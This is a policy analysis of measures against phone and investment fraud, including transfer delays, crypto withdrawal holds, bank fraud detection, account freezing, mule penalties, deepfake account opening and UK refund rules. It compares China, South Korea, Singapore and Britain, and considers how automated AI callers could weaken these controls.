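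Transfers by phone, online, at a branch counter or at the smart terminals in 10,000 ICBC branches remained immediate, and ICBC recommended these methods to customers in a hurry. A gang could avoid the delay by telling the victim to make the transfer in a banking app.

The PBC relaxed the rule in 2019. Its officials said that gangs had changed how they moved money and that few still used ATMs, while many banks wanted to offer immediate transfers again because the wait inconvenienced ordinary customers. Banks had also added Chinese voice prompts and fraud warnings to their machines. An ATM could now transfer money in real time if its screen showed the recipient's partly masked name, the account number and the amount, and stated in Chinese that the transfer would be immediate. These conditions also applied to the English screens, to address the trick that had prompted the delay.

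It is hard to say how much the delay itself achieved. The officials said it had "effectively intercepted" ATM frauds but gave no count of revoked transfers or money saved. Better screens and the general move to phone payments would also have reduced ATM fraud. China Daily reported that online payments had more than doubled by the third quarter of 2016, before the rule began. The PBC acknowledged in 2019 that fraud as a whole had not been fundamentally curbed, and that gangs were increasingly moving the proceeds through payment companies instead of banks. The delay probably blocked a method that gangs were already beginning to abandon.

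### South Korea's withdrawal delay and the move to cash

From 26 June 2012, South Korea made recipients wait ten minutes before withdrawing a transfer of 3 million won or more from an ATM. The threshold was well chosen for the frauds of the time. ATM Marketplace reports that more than 90 percent of legitimate transfers were below it, while 84 percent of phishing demands were at or above it.

Losses still rose. The Korea Herald reported in 2015 that financial fraud had cost 115.4 billion won in 2012, 136.5 billion in 2013 and 216.5 billion in 2014, and that the FSS was considering a stricter delay. Losses might have risen faster without the rule, but the ten-minute delay did not reverse the trend.

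The authorities lowered the threshold to 1 million won (about $660 at 2026 exchange rates) in 2015. Korea Pro's *South Korean authorities struggle to keep pace with evolving phishing tactics* (2024) describes this as a cut in the withdrawal limit, but the amounts match the threshold for the delay. The wait is now 30 minutes, according to the FSS's 2023 guide to voice phishing. According to a customer notice from Hana Bank, one of the largest South Korean banks, an account holder who receives a single deposit of at least 1 million won cannot withdraw that amount or transfer it onward at an ATM for 30 minutes, even if the balance changes in the meantime.

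The notice also shows two ways around the delay. The delay does not apply at branch counters, although a mule who withdraws money there has to face a teller. The threshold applies to each deposit separately, so a gang could avoid the delay by asking for 10 million won in eleven transfers of just under 1 million.

Customers can also sign up for a longer delay on their own transfers. They choose a wait of at least three hours and can cancel a payment until 30 minutes before it goes through. They must visit a branch to turn the service off, so a caller cannot talk them through disabling it over the phone. However, customers have to sign up before the gang calls, and they can exempt accounts they register in advance.

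By 2021 the gangs had largely given up transfers. Asia Economy's *Brazen Voice Phishing Scammer... Started Losing Money on the Spot* reports that in 2018 account transfers made up 89.7 percent of voice phishing cases and cash handovers 7.5 percent. Between late February and late September 2021, victims gave the money to a collector in person in 9,475 (77 percent) of the 12,272 cases counted by the Seoul police. In one of these cases, a 68-year-old man called the FSS to check a fake prosecutor's story. The gang intercepted the call, and he handed 75 million won to a supposed FSS employee who came to his home.

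Asia Economy reports in its headline that the change took two years, but 2018 to 2021 is closer to three. The two figures may cover different areas, because the later one comes from the Seoul police. National police figures in the FSS guide are more consistent and show the same reversal, from 8.6 percent in 2019 to 64.3 percent in 2022.

When the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which makes South Korean financial policy, announced new measures in September 2022, it said that controls on transfers had worked and that gangs had switched to other methods. Asia Economy specifically mentions frozen payments and delayed withdrawals. But the timing does not fit if the delay was the only cause. The lower threshold had been in place since 2015, and three years later nine in ten cases were still transfers. In South Jeolla, a province in the southwest, cash handovers began to rise only in 2020,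 according to Kim's *Increase in Face-to-Face Extortion Type Voice Phishing Crimes Requires Caution*.

Several other causes probably contributed to the growth in handovers. Asia Economy's *The Paradox of Regulations on Fraudulent Bank Accounts* describes checks on why customers wanted new accounts, introduced in 2012, and low-limit accounts, introduced in 2016 for people who could not document a purpose. Both measures made mule accounts harder to get, but they came well before 2020. The pandemic fits the dates better. Korea Pro links the growth in handovers to an economic downturn that left young people open to advertisements for easy work. People in their twenties made up 42 percent of those arrested between April 2021 and April 2022, twice the share of people in their thirties. The pandemic explains why collectors were easy to recruit, but it is less clear why gangs would choose to meet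 victims in person during one.

The law gave gangs a reason to collect cash in person. It did not count a cash handover as telecommunications fraud, so banks could not promptly freeze the account where a collector had deposited the money, even if the police had caught the collector. Song reported the gap in September 2022 in *ATM Non-Face-to-Face Deposit Limit Reduced to 500,000 KRW per Transaction*, and Korea Pro dates the law that closed it to November 2023.

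Losses from account transfers fell steeply, from 672.0 billion won in 2019 to 145.1 billion in 2022. The FSS attributes part of this to the pandemic, which it says reduced fraud activity generally. The 30-minute delay can't explain the fall, because it was already in force in 2019. These figures also leave out most of the money lost. For 2021, the FSC's *Financial Measures to Stamp Out Vishing Scams* (2022) gives total losses of 774.4 billion won, while Song's *Last Year, Voice Phishing Losses Decreased by 28%* gives 168.2 billion for the cases the FSS tracks. The two agencies count differently, but more than three-quarters of the money probably went by routes that a delay on bank transfers does not affect.

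In 2022 the FSC tightened the limits on cash deposits made at ATMs without a card or passbook. Collectors had been using these deposits to pay stolen money into accounts, up to 1 million won at a time and with no limit on what an account could receive. The FSC halved the limit on each deposit and capped what one account could receive this way at 3 million won a day. It expected little inconvenience because such deposits were only 0.36 percent of all transfers and 99.56 percent of the receiving accounts took in less than 3 million won a day.

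The daily cap matters much more than the limit on each deposit because it increases the number of mule accounts a gang needs. The FSC pointed out in a question-and-answer reported by Song that honest customers could split a larger deposit, and a collector can do the same. Before the change, a collector with 50 million won needed 50 deposits and one account. Afterwards, the collector needs 100 deposits and, to finish the same day, 17 accounts.

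### Holding withdrawals of cryptocurrency

Gangs could also move money out through crypto, and here the evidence for delays is strongest. Since 2019, South Korean exchanges had voluntarily made new users wait 72 hours after depositing won before they could send crypto to an outside wallet. In the second half of 2024, three exchanges dropped the delay, partly because it inconvenienced customers. Asia Economy's *["To Prevent Voice Phishing Abuse" Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System]* gives the average monthly number of fraud-related account freezes before and after the change.

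| Exchange | Delay dropped | Monthly freezes before | Monthly freezes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bithumb | September 2024 | 13 | 402 |
| Coinone | October 2024 | 3 | 83 |
| Korbit | July 2024 | 0 | 29 |

A general rise in fraud is unlikely to explain increases of around thirtyfold at Bithumb and Coinone, especially as the exchanges dropped the delay in different months. But the table probably overstates how much fraud the delay prevents overall. Some of these gangs may have moved from exchanges that kept their delays, in which case total fraud rose by less. A freeze also shows only that somebody reported a fraud, so the gang may not have got the money out. The clearest lesson from Asia Economy's figures is that gangs notice quickly when an exchange drops its delay.

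All won-based exchanges adopted a common rule on 24 June 2025. According to DAXA (2025), the exchanges' industry body, a customer's first deposit blocks all crypto withdrawals for 72 hours. Each later deposit blocks withdrawals of the same value for 24 hours.

The rule had a large gap because each exchange set its own criteria for exempting customers. One looked at trading days and membership history, another at the number of deposits and withdrawals. A gang could build up such a record in advance. Between June and September 2025, 1,490 of the 2,526 exchange accounts used in fraud were exempt, according to FSC figures reported by 채 (2026) in *거래소 출금 지연 뚫렸다*. These exempt accounts were responsible for 170.5 billion of the 225.7 billion won in losses, or 75.5 percent. The average exempt account was linked to about 114 million won in losses, roughly twice the figure for the others.

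In April 2026 the exchanges adopted uniform exemption criteria. They must now consider how often and how long a customer has traded and the amounts deposited and withdrawn. They must also refuse customers who meet certain disqualifying conditions. In a simulation on customers at the end of 2025, fewer than 1 percent of those previously exempt still qualified. Exchanges must review exempt customers, including the source of their money, at least once a year. Customers can still withdraw immediately for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as avoiding a forced sale of their holdings.

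The change should close most of the route that exempt accounts provided, but the 1,036 accounts subject to the delay were still linked to 55.2 billion won. The exemption figures cover only four months in 2025, so they can't show how the stricter criteria have performed. In March 2026, the National Assembly passed a law that strengthens the arrangement by placing loss-prevention duties on exchanges from October, according to the FSC's *Revised Rules on Telecom-based Financial Fraud* (2026).

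In August 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency also asked all crypto exchanges, regardless of size, to restrict crypto withdrawals for a time after a customer deposits money or buys crypto. It told them to watch customers who make large or frequent withdrawals soon after the restriction ends, which addresses the simplest way around a delay, waiting until it is over.

### Holding every payment or only some

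China delayed every ATM transfer to another person. A targeted delay affects fewer honest customers, but it requires deciding in advance which payments are dangerous, and gangs can try to make their payments look exempt. The rules differ mainly in how the dangerous payments are identified.

| Rule | What triggers the wait | Length | How a gang can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, ATM transfers, 2016 to 2019 | any transfer to another person | 24 hours | use an app or a counter |
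| South Korea, ATM withdrawals | a single deposit of 1 million won or more | 30 minutes | send smaller amounts or collect cash |
| South Korea, crypto withdrawals | a deposit of won | 72 hours, then 24 hours for later deposits | obtain an exemption or wait |
| United Kingdom, since October 2024 | the bank's reasonable suspicion of fraud | up to four business days | coach the victim to reassure the bank |
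| Singapore, major banks, since October 2025 | more than half of a balance of S$50,000 or more leaving within 24 hours | 24 hours, or the bank refuses the payment | spread the payments over several days |

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, and most domestic transfers take seconds. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and can use the time to contact the customer or the police. These holds are optional, but the reimbursement requirement encourages banks to use them.

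Singapore combines cooling-off periods with fixed triggers. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, a customer who activates a digital security token on a new device cannot add payees or raise transfer limits for at least 12 hours. This delay mainly helps when a thief has taken over the account, because someone deceived by a fake police officer normally uses their usual phone. The trigger that detects account draining covers both situations because it depends on how much money leaves the account, not on who sends it.

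South Korea has similar waits for new accounts and loans. For the first three days, the FSC's 2022 package stopped people who had opened an account remotely from transferring money through open banking, which lets one app move money between several banks. Asia Economy's *Rising Urgent Cash Demand... Credit Card Companies on Alert* reports that the FSS has recommended a two-hour wait on credit card loans since 2012. In 2023 Hyundai Card applied the same wait to cash advances of 3 million won or more by customers who had not taken one in the past year. Such rules make it harder for a gang to raise L by persuading victims to borrow.

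Most payments stopped by targeted holds are still never confirmed as fraud. In 2025 the five largest South Korean banks took temporary measures against 157,000 transactions flagged by their fraud detection systems and confirmed 8,760 of them, about one in 18, as voice phishing, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). Some of the rest may have been unconfirmed fraud, but in many cases the measures presumably delayed honest customers. Edaily's *보이스피싱 의심거래 55만건 탐지했지만…송금 제동은 12%뿐* (2026) reports that regulators think banks are reluctant to hold payments because customers complain.

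Delays can stop fraud but also hold up legitimate payments, which is a reason to use short waits on many payments and long waits on a few. A half-hour hold on an ATM withdrawal inconveniences people slightly, while a day's hold on every transfer can stop someone from paying a deposit on a flat. A long hold is easier to justify when the payment would take most of a customer's savings.

### Delays against an automated caller

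A hold on a transfer or withdrawal lasts just as long whether a person or an AI model made the scam call, so AI weakens holds less than it weakens controls that rely on noticing a strange accent or a clumsy script. But the victim has to change their mind before the hold ends, and an automated caller can spend that whole time persuading them not to.

Human gangs already do this with the self-confinement method that Financial News described, which keeps victims isolated for days, far longer than South Korea's 30-minute delay. An AI agent can do some of the same work for far less money. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an agent kept up friendships by text for a week, longer than the 72-hour crypto hold and usually longer than four business days. But those volunteers had nothing at stake, and an agent on the phone can't keep relatives out of the room.

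The earlier profit example, again with invented rates, shows how cheaper coaching could weaken a payment hold. Suppose a 24-hour hold leads 40 percent of victims whose payments would otherwise go through to cancel in time. The pass rate s falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and income per person contacted falls from $8.40 to $5.04. If the gang coaches victims through the hold and only 10 percent cancel, s is 0.63 and income is $7.56.

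At the earlier figure of $200 per victim, a human caller's coaching costs 30 cents per person contacted and brings in $2.52, so gangs can already afford to coach anyone with large savings. Coaching at $200 pays for itself only if the gang is taking more than about $1,200 from the victim. If an automated caller does it for $10, that threshold falls to about $60. Delays protect people with modest savings today because nobody will spend a day talking to them, and automated callers would remove much of that protection.

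AI agents also make it easier to split payments. An agent can talk a victim through eleven transfers of just under 1 million won while doing the same with hundreds of others. A rule like Singapore's, which adds up all payments over 24 hours, is harder to beat this way. But a victim with S$100,000 could still send S$50,000 one day and S$25,000 the next without going over half the balance on either day. The remaining S$25,000 could go on the third day, because the rule does not apply to balances that small. A human caller might not want to spend three days on this, but an agent could.

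Delays are harder for scammers to get around when somebody other than the victim can act. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, allows the police to order banks to restrict the account of a person they believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. Scammers can't get around the restriction by coaching the victim, although somebody first has to alert the police. Because the state is overriding a competent adult's decision about their own savings, an order makes sense only when the evidence of fraud is strong.

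A hold on withdrawals can also help even when the gang has coached its victims, because money from several of them can be waiting in the same mule account, and one report may be enough to freeze it all. If each coached victim has only a 10 percent chance of reporting the fraud in time, the chance that at least one of four will do so is about 34 percent. The gang can avoid this by using a separate account for each victim, but it then needs four times as many accounts.

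## Detecting suspicious payments and freezing accounts

Banks use their fraud detection systems to choose payments for a targeted hold. A payment scores high if it is unusual for the customer or goes to an account that looks suspicious. *What the scammer said with a smile "Push harder"* (Bae, 2026) gives two examples from KakaoBank, a South Korean internet-only bank: a large sum going to an account with no earlier activity, and a transfer made just after the customer has broken a savings plan.

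When the system flags a payment with a high score, the bank may hold the payment or block the account while an employee calls the customer to ask who wanted the money and why. If the answers are satisfactory, the bank releases the payment. Otherwise it keeps the block in place and may send the customer to a branch or the police. If the money has already left, the receiving bank can freeze the mule account once somebody reports it and return whatever money remains.

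KakaoBank's system flags about 500 cases a day, and its staff make about 200 calls. Bae observed twelve of these employees. One spoke to a customer in his seventies whose phone had a malicious app on it. During the short call, the employee guessed the details of the scam, including a fake consumer agency and a prosecutor who spoke of illicit funds, but the customer had been ordered not to talk to the bank and suspected the employee instead. Another employee called a man in his twenties whose account had received suspicious money. He said it came from an acquaintance but didn't know the person's age or where they lived, and the bank froze the account immediately.

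### Why most flags are not confirmed as fraud

Most calls of this kind reach people who are not being defrauded. The earlier figure of one confirmed fraud in 18 covers only the payments that South Korea's five largest banks temporarily held or blocked. The Korea Times also reports the much larger number of payments that the banks flagged, and the figures for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
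| Flagged | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
| Acted on | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Confirmed, as a share of those acted on | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Confirmed, as a share of those flagged | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Even good software can produce shares this low, because fraud is rare among bank transfers and a small error rate on honest payments produces far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that one transfer in 100,000 is fraudulent, and that a system catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest transfer in 1,000. Among 10 million transfers, it would flag 90 of the 100 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Catching the other ten frauds would hardly change that share, but cutting the false flags to a tenth would raise it to about one in twelve.

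More fraud also raises the share of correct flags, even if the software stays the same. The share rose in South Korea in 2025, but that was a record year for voice phishing losses.

An unconfirmed payment may still be a fraud. The count of 8,760 covers only payments that a bank acted on, so it leaves out any fraud among the other 953,000 flagged payments. If one in 100 of those was fraudulent, the real number would be more than twice as high. A customer who heeds the warning and gives up the payment may never report anything, and one who insists that the payment is genuine may not find out for weeks. The 5.6 percent is therefore a minimum. The figures also leave out frauds that the systems never flagged, so they can't show what share of all fraud the banks catch.

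### Customers who argue with their bank

A man in his sixties, whom Bae calls Mr A, joined an online chat room in January 2026 that offered free lessons in share trading. In February he paid in about 1.1 billion won (some $730,000) after being promised a 700 percent return. His bank's system flagged large transfers to virtual accounts and to accounts in foreigners' names, and an employee froze his account and asked him to come to a branch. Staff there warned him, with a police officer present. He told them it was not a scam and asked them to lift the freeze.

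The scammer was coaching Mr A by text message, telling him that the money was his own, that he did not need to explain himself in detail, and that he could take a harder line with the bank. The bank lifted the first freeze, which had delayed him by a few days at most, and Mr A sent more money. The bank then froze the account again, and one of its employees joined the scammer's chat room to collect evidence. The second freeze stopped further deposits, which led Mr A to try to withdraw his investment. He realised he had been tricked only when the scammer demanded a fee of 200 million won.

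South Korean law requires banks to look for unusual transactions and to restrict accounts that may belong to victims. Banks must lift the restriction if checks show that the customer is not a victim, but each bank decides how thorough those checks are. In January 2026 a Seoul court considered a case in which the checks were weak. A customer, Mr C, had cancelled a deposit of 1.6 billion won in July 2024 and begun sending the money to scammers. Bank D restricted his account. He called to say that he was buying shares, and the bank asked whether any relative or acquaintance had recently requested a photo of his ID or an account number. It then lifted the restriction, and he sent 406 million won that day. The bank later restricted the account again and lifted the restriction in much the same way.

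The next day another victim reported the receiving account. Bank D called Mr C and told him the recipients were scammers, but by then he thought the employee was the scammer. The call ended with the employee telling him to do as he wished. His losses grew to more than 1.5 billion won. The court found that the bank's measures were only perfunctory and ordered it to pay 30 percent, about 461 million won. Both sides have appealed.

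Bank D's question might have caught a scammer posing as a family member, but it had little chance of working on a man who believed in his investment and whom the gang had already prepared. The report from another victim was much better evidence because it did not depend on what the customer believed. Bank D had that report while it still held most of the money, but did not use it to restrict the account a third time.

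### Sharing information between banks, phone companies and police

This kind of evidence is spread across many organisations. Edaily's *보이스피싱 정보 한곳에 모았더니…664억원 피해 막았다* (2026) describes a fake prosecutor who told someone close to retirement to install a remote-control app and open a new mobile phone line. A phone company can see the new line and a bank can see an unusual transfer, but each looks fairly innocent by itself.

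In October 2025, South Korea launched the AI-based Anti-Phishing Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) to combine such signals. By the end of July 2026, its members had shared 463,000 pieces of information and stopped 66.36 billion won (about $44 million) in transfers, according to *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%*, a Money Today report. Victims lost 632.4 billion won over the same ten months, so the platform stopped about one won for every ten that the gangs took. The total stopped may include money that customers later sent to the gangs by another route.

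Until August 2026 the platform relied mostly on information from banks. The FSC's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026) describes rules that took effect on 4 August and let phone companies, investigators, crypto exchanges and prepaid payment services contribute too, without the consent of the person concerned. They can share account numbers and transaction histories, phone numbers and their users' details, data on malicious apps, and activity that a financial company finds suspicious. Members can also use one another's data to cut off phone numbers. The rules set standards for managing and deleting personal data, which are needed to protect the many honest people whose payments a system wrongly flags.

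The Financial Security Institute, which operates the platform, also supplies a detection model. *내달 인뱅3사 AI모델 탑재로 보이스피싱 방지 플랫폼 진화* (정, 2026) reported in September that the country's three internet-only banks would install the model in October.

Gangs have begun to send money through prepaid services. 서 (2026) reports in *보이스피싱, 소액으로 여러 번 노린다"..5대은행 지급정지 3.5배 급증* that in the first half of 2026 the five largest banks froze 3.5 times as many accounts over stolen money that had arrived this way. The gangs were repeatedly taking small sums. Small payments look more like ordinary ones, and a bank that sees only its own part of the chain has less information for judging whether a payment is suspicious.

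In a test in Singapore, the police gave selected banks the numbers and holders' details of accounts linked to scams. For each account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The gangs therefore lost at least two accounts for each report, which hurts them most if they are short of mule accounts.

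### Freezing accounts and refunding what is left

A South Korean victim can report a fraud to their own bank, to the bank that holds the scammer's account, or to a call centre at the FSS. The bank freezes the receiving account, cancels the account holder's claim to the stolen money and uses that money to refund the victim.

The number of accounts frozen over phone fraud in South Korea rose from 57,990 in 2021 to 102,307 in 2025, while the share of losses refunded fell from 35.9 to 26.3 percent (최, 2026, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야*). In many cases the gang had already moved the money to another account or turned it into crypto. The Korea Inclusive Finance Research Institute, a think tank, concludes that the country should judge its work by how many payments it stops before the money is sent, rather than by how many accounts it freezes.

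The institute wants to connect private warning services to the network that carries interbank payments. In 2025, one such service, TheCheat, identified 12.19 million suspect payments just before customers sent them, eleven times as many as the five banks flagged. Banks therefore could not follow up most of these warnings with a phone call. The refund rate suggests that prevention is worth more than freezing, but freezes still returned about a quarter of the money.

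Crypto used to fall outside the refund procedure. Since 1 October 2026, according to Jung's *New protections for voice phishing victims involving virtual assets* (2026), exchanges have had to suspend accounts, extinguish claims and refund victims as banks do. Under the rules described in the FSC's *Rules Change Proposed to Enable Loss Refund from Voice Phishing Scams* (2026), a victim who lost coins receives the same kind and quantity. If the gang has exchanged won for coins, or coins for won, the victim is refunded in whichever the account held when the exchange froze it. A victim who has never used crypto would have little use for coins, so designated firms can sell them and pay out cash. These rules help only if the coins are still at an exchange, because no company can freeze a wallet that the gang controls itself.

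In Singapore, the police Anti-Scam Centre works directly with bank staff, and people who are unsure about a call can ring a national helpline at any hour. In the first half of 2026, the centre reported recovering S$97.7 million of the S$410.6 million that victims lost, or 24 percent. The police count money as recovered once it is frozen, according to a footnote in their brief, so victims may get back less. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with South Korea's 26.3 percent, which measures money refunded. The Singapore police froze about S$8 million in crypto, equal to about 12 percent of the S$65.5 million in crypto losses.

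The centre and its partners also prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses by reaching victims in time. Together with the money lost, this makes S$537.7 million that victims sent or were about to send. The gangs kept about 58 percent of it. In the invented profit example, 56 percent of the money gets past both the payment stage and the freeze without any extra controls. That share would have to fall below 1 percent to ruin the automated gang.

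Gangs can also use fast freezes to extort account holders. *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise*, a report in Asia Economy, describes a 2023 FSS warning about scammers who sent small sums from a victim's account to several other people's accounts, so that the banks suspended them all. The scammers then asked each holder, who had done nothing except receive money, for a settlement fee to have the suspension lifted. A bank could remove most of the gang's leverage by freezing only the disputed sum, but a real money mule could then keep using the account for the next victim's money.

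### Penalties for people who sell their accounts

Closing an account does little if its holder can open another. In 2016 the PBC made banks restrict anyone the police identified as having sold, rented, lent or bought an account. For five years the person could use a bank account only at the counter and could not use payment accounts. They could not open new accounts for three years, which the PBC raised to five in 2019. The PBC also required customers opening an account to sign a statement that they knew the penalties.

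In August 2023, a Sichuan man with the pseudonym Luo Ye answered an advertisement for part-time work, met a stranger in a car in Chengdu and let the stranger pass 20,000 yuan through his bank card, according to Caixin's *China Fleshes Out Telecom Fraud Rules to Ensure Punishments Fit the Crime* (2024). Luo was told the transfer would help online streamers avoid tax. He suspected this was illegal, but thought 20,000 yuan, his card's daily limit, was too little to matter. He earned 1,200 yuan (about $165) and spent ten days in detention.

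When Luo was released, all his bank cards were frozen. At one point his employer could not even pay in his salary, *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud* reports (Tan, 2024). He fell behind on his debts. The police eventually gave him a certificate that let him use one card at the counter. He learned about the five-year restriction from the officers on his case and never received a formal notice, so he did not know how to appeal. The threat of the restriction could hardly have deterred him from lending his card, since he does not seem to have known about it at the time.

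New rules that took effect on 1 December 2024 set restrictions of up to three years for people convicted of crimes linked to telecom fraud and up to two years for those who sold accounts or habitually lent them. The authorities must now give written notice of the reasons, the length of the restriction and how to appeal. People under restriction can still make essential payments and keep one phone card that was not involved in the fraud. Some local governments had threatened the welfare benefits of offenders' families, but the 2024 rules limit the penalty to the offender.

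Luo lent his card, so his case shows a disproportionate penalty more than a mistaken one. The extortion victims in South Korea were cut off by mistake. Both Luo and the victims needed a notice stating the reason and someone who could review the decision quickly.

Singapore punishes money mules more harshly. The police investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers in the first half of 2026 and charged at least 470. Courts have been able to order caning for scam offences since 30 December 2025. The government also limits what identified mules and scammers can open, and since July 2026 these limits have covered their use of Singpass, the national digital identity, to register bank accounts, mobile lines and companies.

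Penalties like these raise the price at which a person will rent out an account. Automation weakens this deterrent, because the automated gang in the earlier example could pay up to $3,800 for account capacity for one more payment, more than twenty times what Luo earned. A long restriction also worries someone with a salary and a mortgage much more than a foreign student about to go home.

### Accounts opened with faked faces

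A gang that can open accounts with stolen identities doesn't need to recruit mules. Many banks let customers open an account on their phones with a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A Dutch man got through this check at the bank ABN AMRO with deepfaked images and opened 46 accounts in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered his advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID.

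The bank noticed the fraud only because he mistakenly combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man in one application. Police then found envelopes with bank cards and PINs in his car, and camera footage showed him paying large sums of cash into the accounts, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification. He had also asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security. He told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes, but it sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, as van Dijke (2026) reports in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*.

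At the ratio in the South Korean prosecution described earlier, 46 accounts would be enough to receive money from about 20 phone fraud victims. Nothing in the case links these accounts to phone fraud, and a large automated gang would need thousands. But the man did not have to pay account holders, and he collected the documents with one fake advertisement, which a language model could do many times over.

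It is harder to say how common this has become. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that Entrust, which sells identity checks, detected 165 percent more deepfakes than a year earlier. Better detection would also raise that number, which excludes deepfakes that went undetected. Some fraudsters use a virtual camera, software that feeds a prepared video into the check in place of the phone's camera, and others replay genuine footage stolen from the person. The World Economic Forum expects such attacks to grow over the next 12 to 15 months, and in *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) it advises companies to look for signs of an injected video as well as a fake face.

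Penalties on mules work less well against faked accounts, because restricting the named holder punishes another victim, such as someone who was trying to rent a flat. South Korea has a partial defence, an online service where people can see all the accounts in their name and suspend them at once. The receiving bank can also detect a faked account once it is used. A new account that has never received a salary, takes in a large transfer and sends it on within minutes looks suspicious, even if the selfie used to open it was convincing.

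### Scoring and telephoning when scams are automated

A bank can score ten times as many payments with little more than extra computing time, but it needs ten times as many people to phone ten times as many customers. If the twelve KakaoBank employees made all 200 of the day's calls, each made about 17. At that rate, the five largest banks would need about 180 people on duty every day to call customers about every payment they flagged in 2025, and 1,800 if the flags rose tenfold.

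Small payments make this worse. Suppose a call costs the bank $5 in staff time and always stops the fraud if there is one. At 5.6 percent precision, the bank spends about $90 for each fraud it stops, far less than the average South Korean loss in 2025 of about 54 million won, or $36,000. If the bank called about every flag, at 0.8 percent precision, it would spend more than $600 for each fraud it stopped. An automated gang can break even on about $480 per victim in the earlier example, and for thefts of that size the calls would cost more than they saved.

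Singapore has tried replacing calls with automated text messages. In May and June 2026, the police and five banks sent more than 3,800 texts to over 3,300 customers they had identified as likely victims. They disrupted over 600 scam attempts and averted losses of more than S$38 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026). CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) reports a later operation in which about 3,300 texts went to 2,700 customers.

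If each disrupted attempt involved a different customer, about 18 percent of those texted in the first operation were being scammed, three times the confirmed share among the payments that South Korean banks acted on. The first figure counts customers and the second counts payments, and police estimates of averted losses assume that the victims would otherwise have paid. The operation texted only about 54 customers a day, fewer than KakaoBank calls. It could easily text many more people, but a smaller share of them would probably be real victims.

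Banks could also have an AI model make the calls, for about what the gang pays for its own. This would remove the obstacle of cost, but customers would still have to believe the caller. Mr C mistook a real employee for a scammer, and an automated voice claiming to come from the bank would sound much like the fraud it was warning about. A gang's model could also coach every victim through the bank's questions, as a scammer coached Mr A.

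The customer's answers will therefore become less useful as evidence. Banks will have to rely more on evidence that the gang can't alter by coaching the victim, such as the receiving account's age, its other payments and reports from earlier victims. In the Singapore trial, sharing that kind of evidence at least doubled the number of mule accounts the banks caught.

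## Making banks and other firms pay for losses

Gathering and using this kind of evidence costs a bank money, while much of the loss it prevents would have fallen on customers. If the law makes the bank refund victims, the bank has a financial reason to pay for better checks. This argument comes from the economics of accidents, where the cheapest way to reduce harm is often to make whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost pay for it. In phone fraud, that isn't always the bank. The bank sees the payment, but a phone company carries the call, and a social media company may have run the advertisement that began the scam. Countries disagree about which of these firms should pay and whether a firm should pay only if it did something wrong.

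### The British reimbursement requirement

Britain first tried voluntary refunds. From May 2019, banks could sign a code under which they refunded victims of authorised payment scams unless an exception applied, such as the customer ignoring a warning. Banks that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. By 2022 the code covered about 90 percent of the relevant payments. In 2023 signatories refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while firms outside the code refunded 17 percent, excluding one bank with its own guarantee. These figures come from *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the current rule.

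Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been compulsory for scams that use Faster Payments, the system behind most instant transfers in Britain. The Bank of England applies similar rules to CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. The victim's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half of it. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and does not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. A victim who sends £10,000 to a mule account gets back at least £9,900, at a cost of £4,950 to each bank, but because of the cap a victim who sends £200,000 may lose £115,000.

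A bank can refuse to refund a customer who, through gross negligence, did not meet a "standard of caution". The standard requires customers to consider the bank's warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. The bank cannot apply this standard or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

The rule covers only payments that individuals, very small businesses and charities make between British accounts. It excludes payments to crypto exchanges, cash that a victim hands to a collector, and transfers between a customer's own accounts unless somebody else controlled the second account. If the young South Korean who bought 50 million won of virtual assets for fake customs officers had done the same in Britain, his bank would probably have owed him nothing.

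### Which banks had a new reason to act

The rule affected some banks' finances differently from others'. Suppose a fraud detection tool costs £800,000 a year and prevents £3 million in losses. Both figures are invented, but the refund rates in the table are the averages that Frontier Economics reports. The last column assumes that every firm now refunds 65 percent of losses and splits the cost with the other bank.

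| Firm considering the tool | Saved in refunds before the rule | Saved in refunds under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, signed the voluntary code | £2.04 million | £975,000 |
| Victim's bank, outside the code | £510,000 | £975,000 |
| Receiving bank | nothing | £975,000 |

Before the rule, only banks that had signed the code would have bought the tool to save money. Under the rule, all three would. The rule changes the receiving bank's position most, which matters because only that bank can close mule accounts.

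For a bank that had signed the code, the saving on its own customers' payments falls by more than half, because the receiving bank now pays half of each refund. The tool in this example still pays for itself, but one costing £1.5 million no longer would. Firms that had signed the code told Frontier Economics that the rule mainly sped up work they had already planned on outgoing payments, and that it had a clearer effect on how they looked for money mules.

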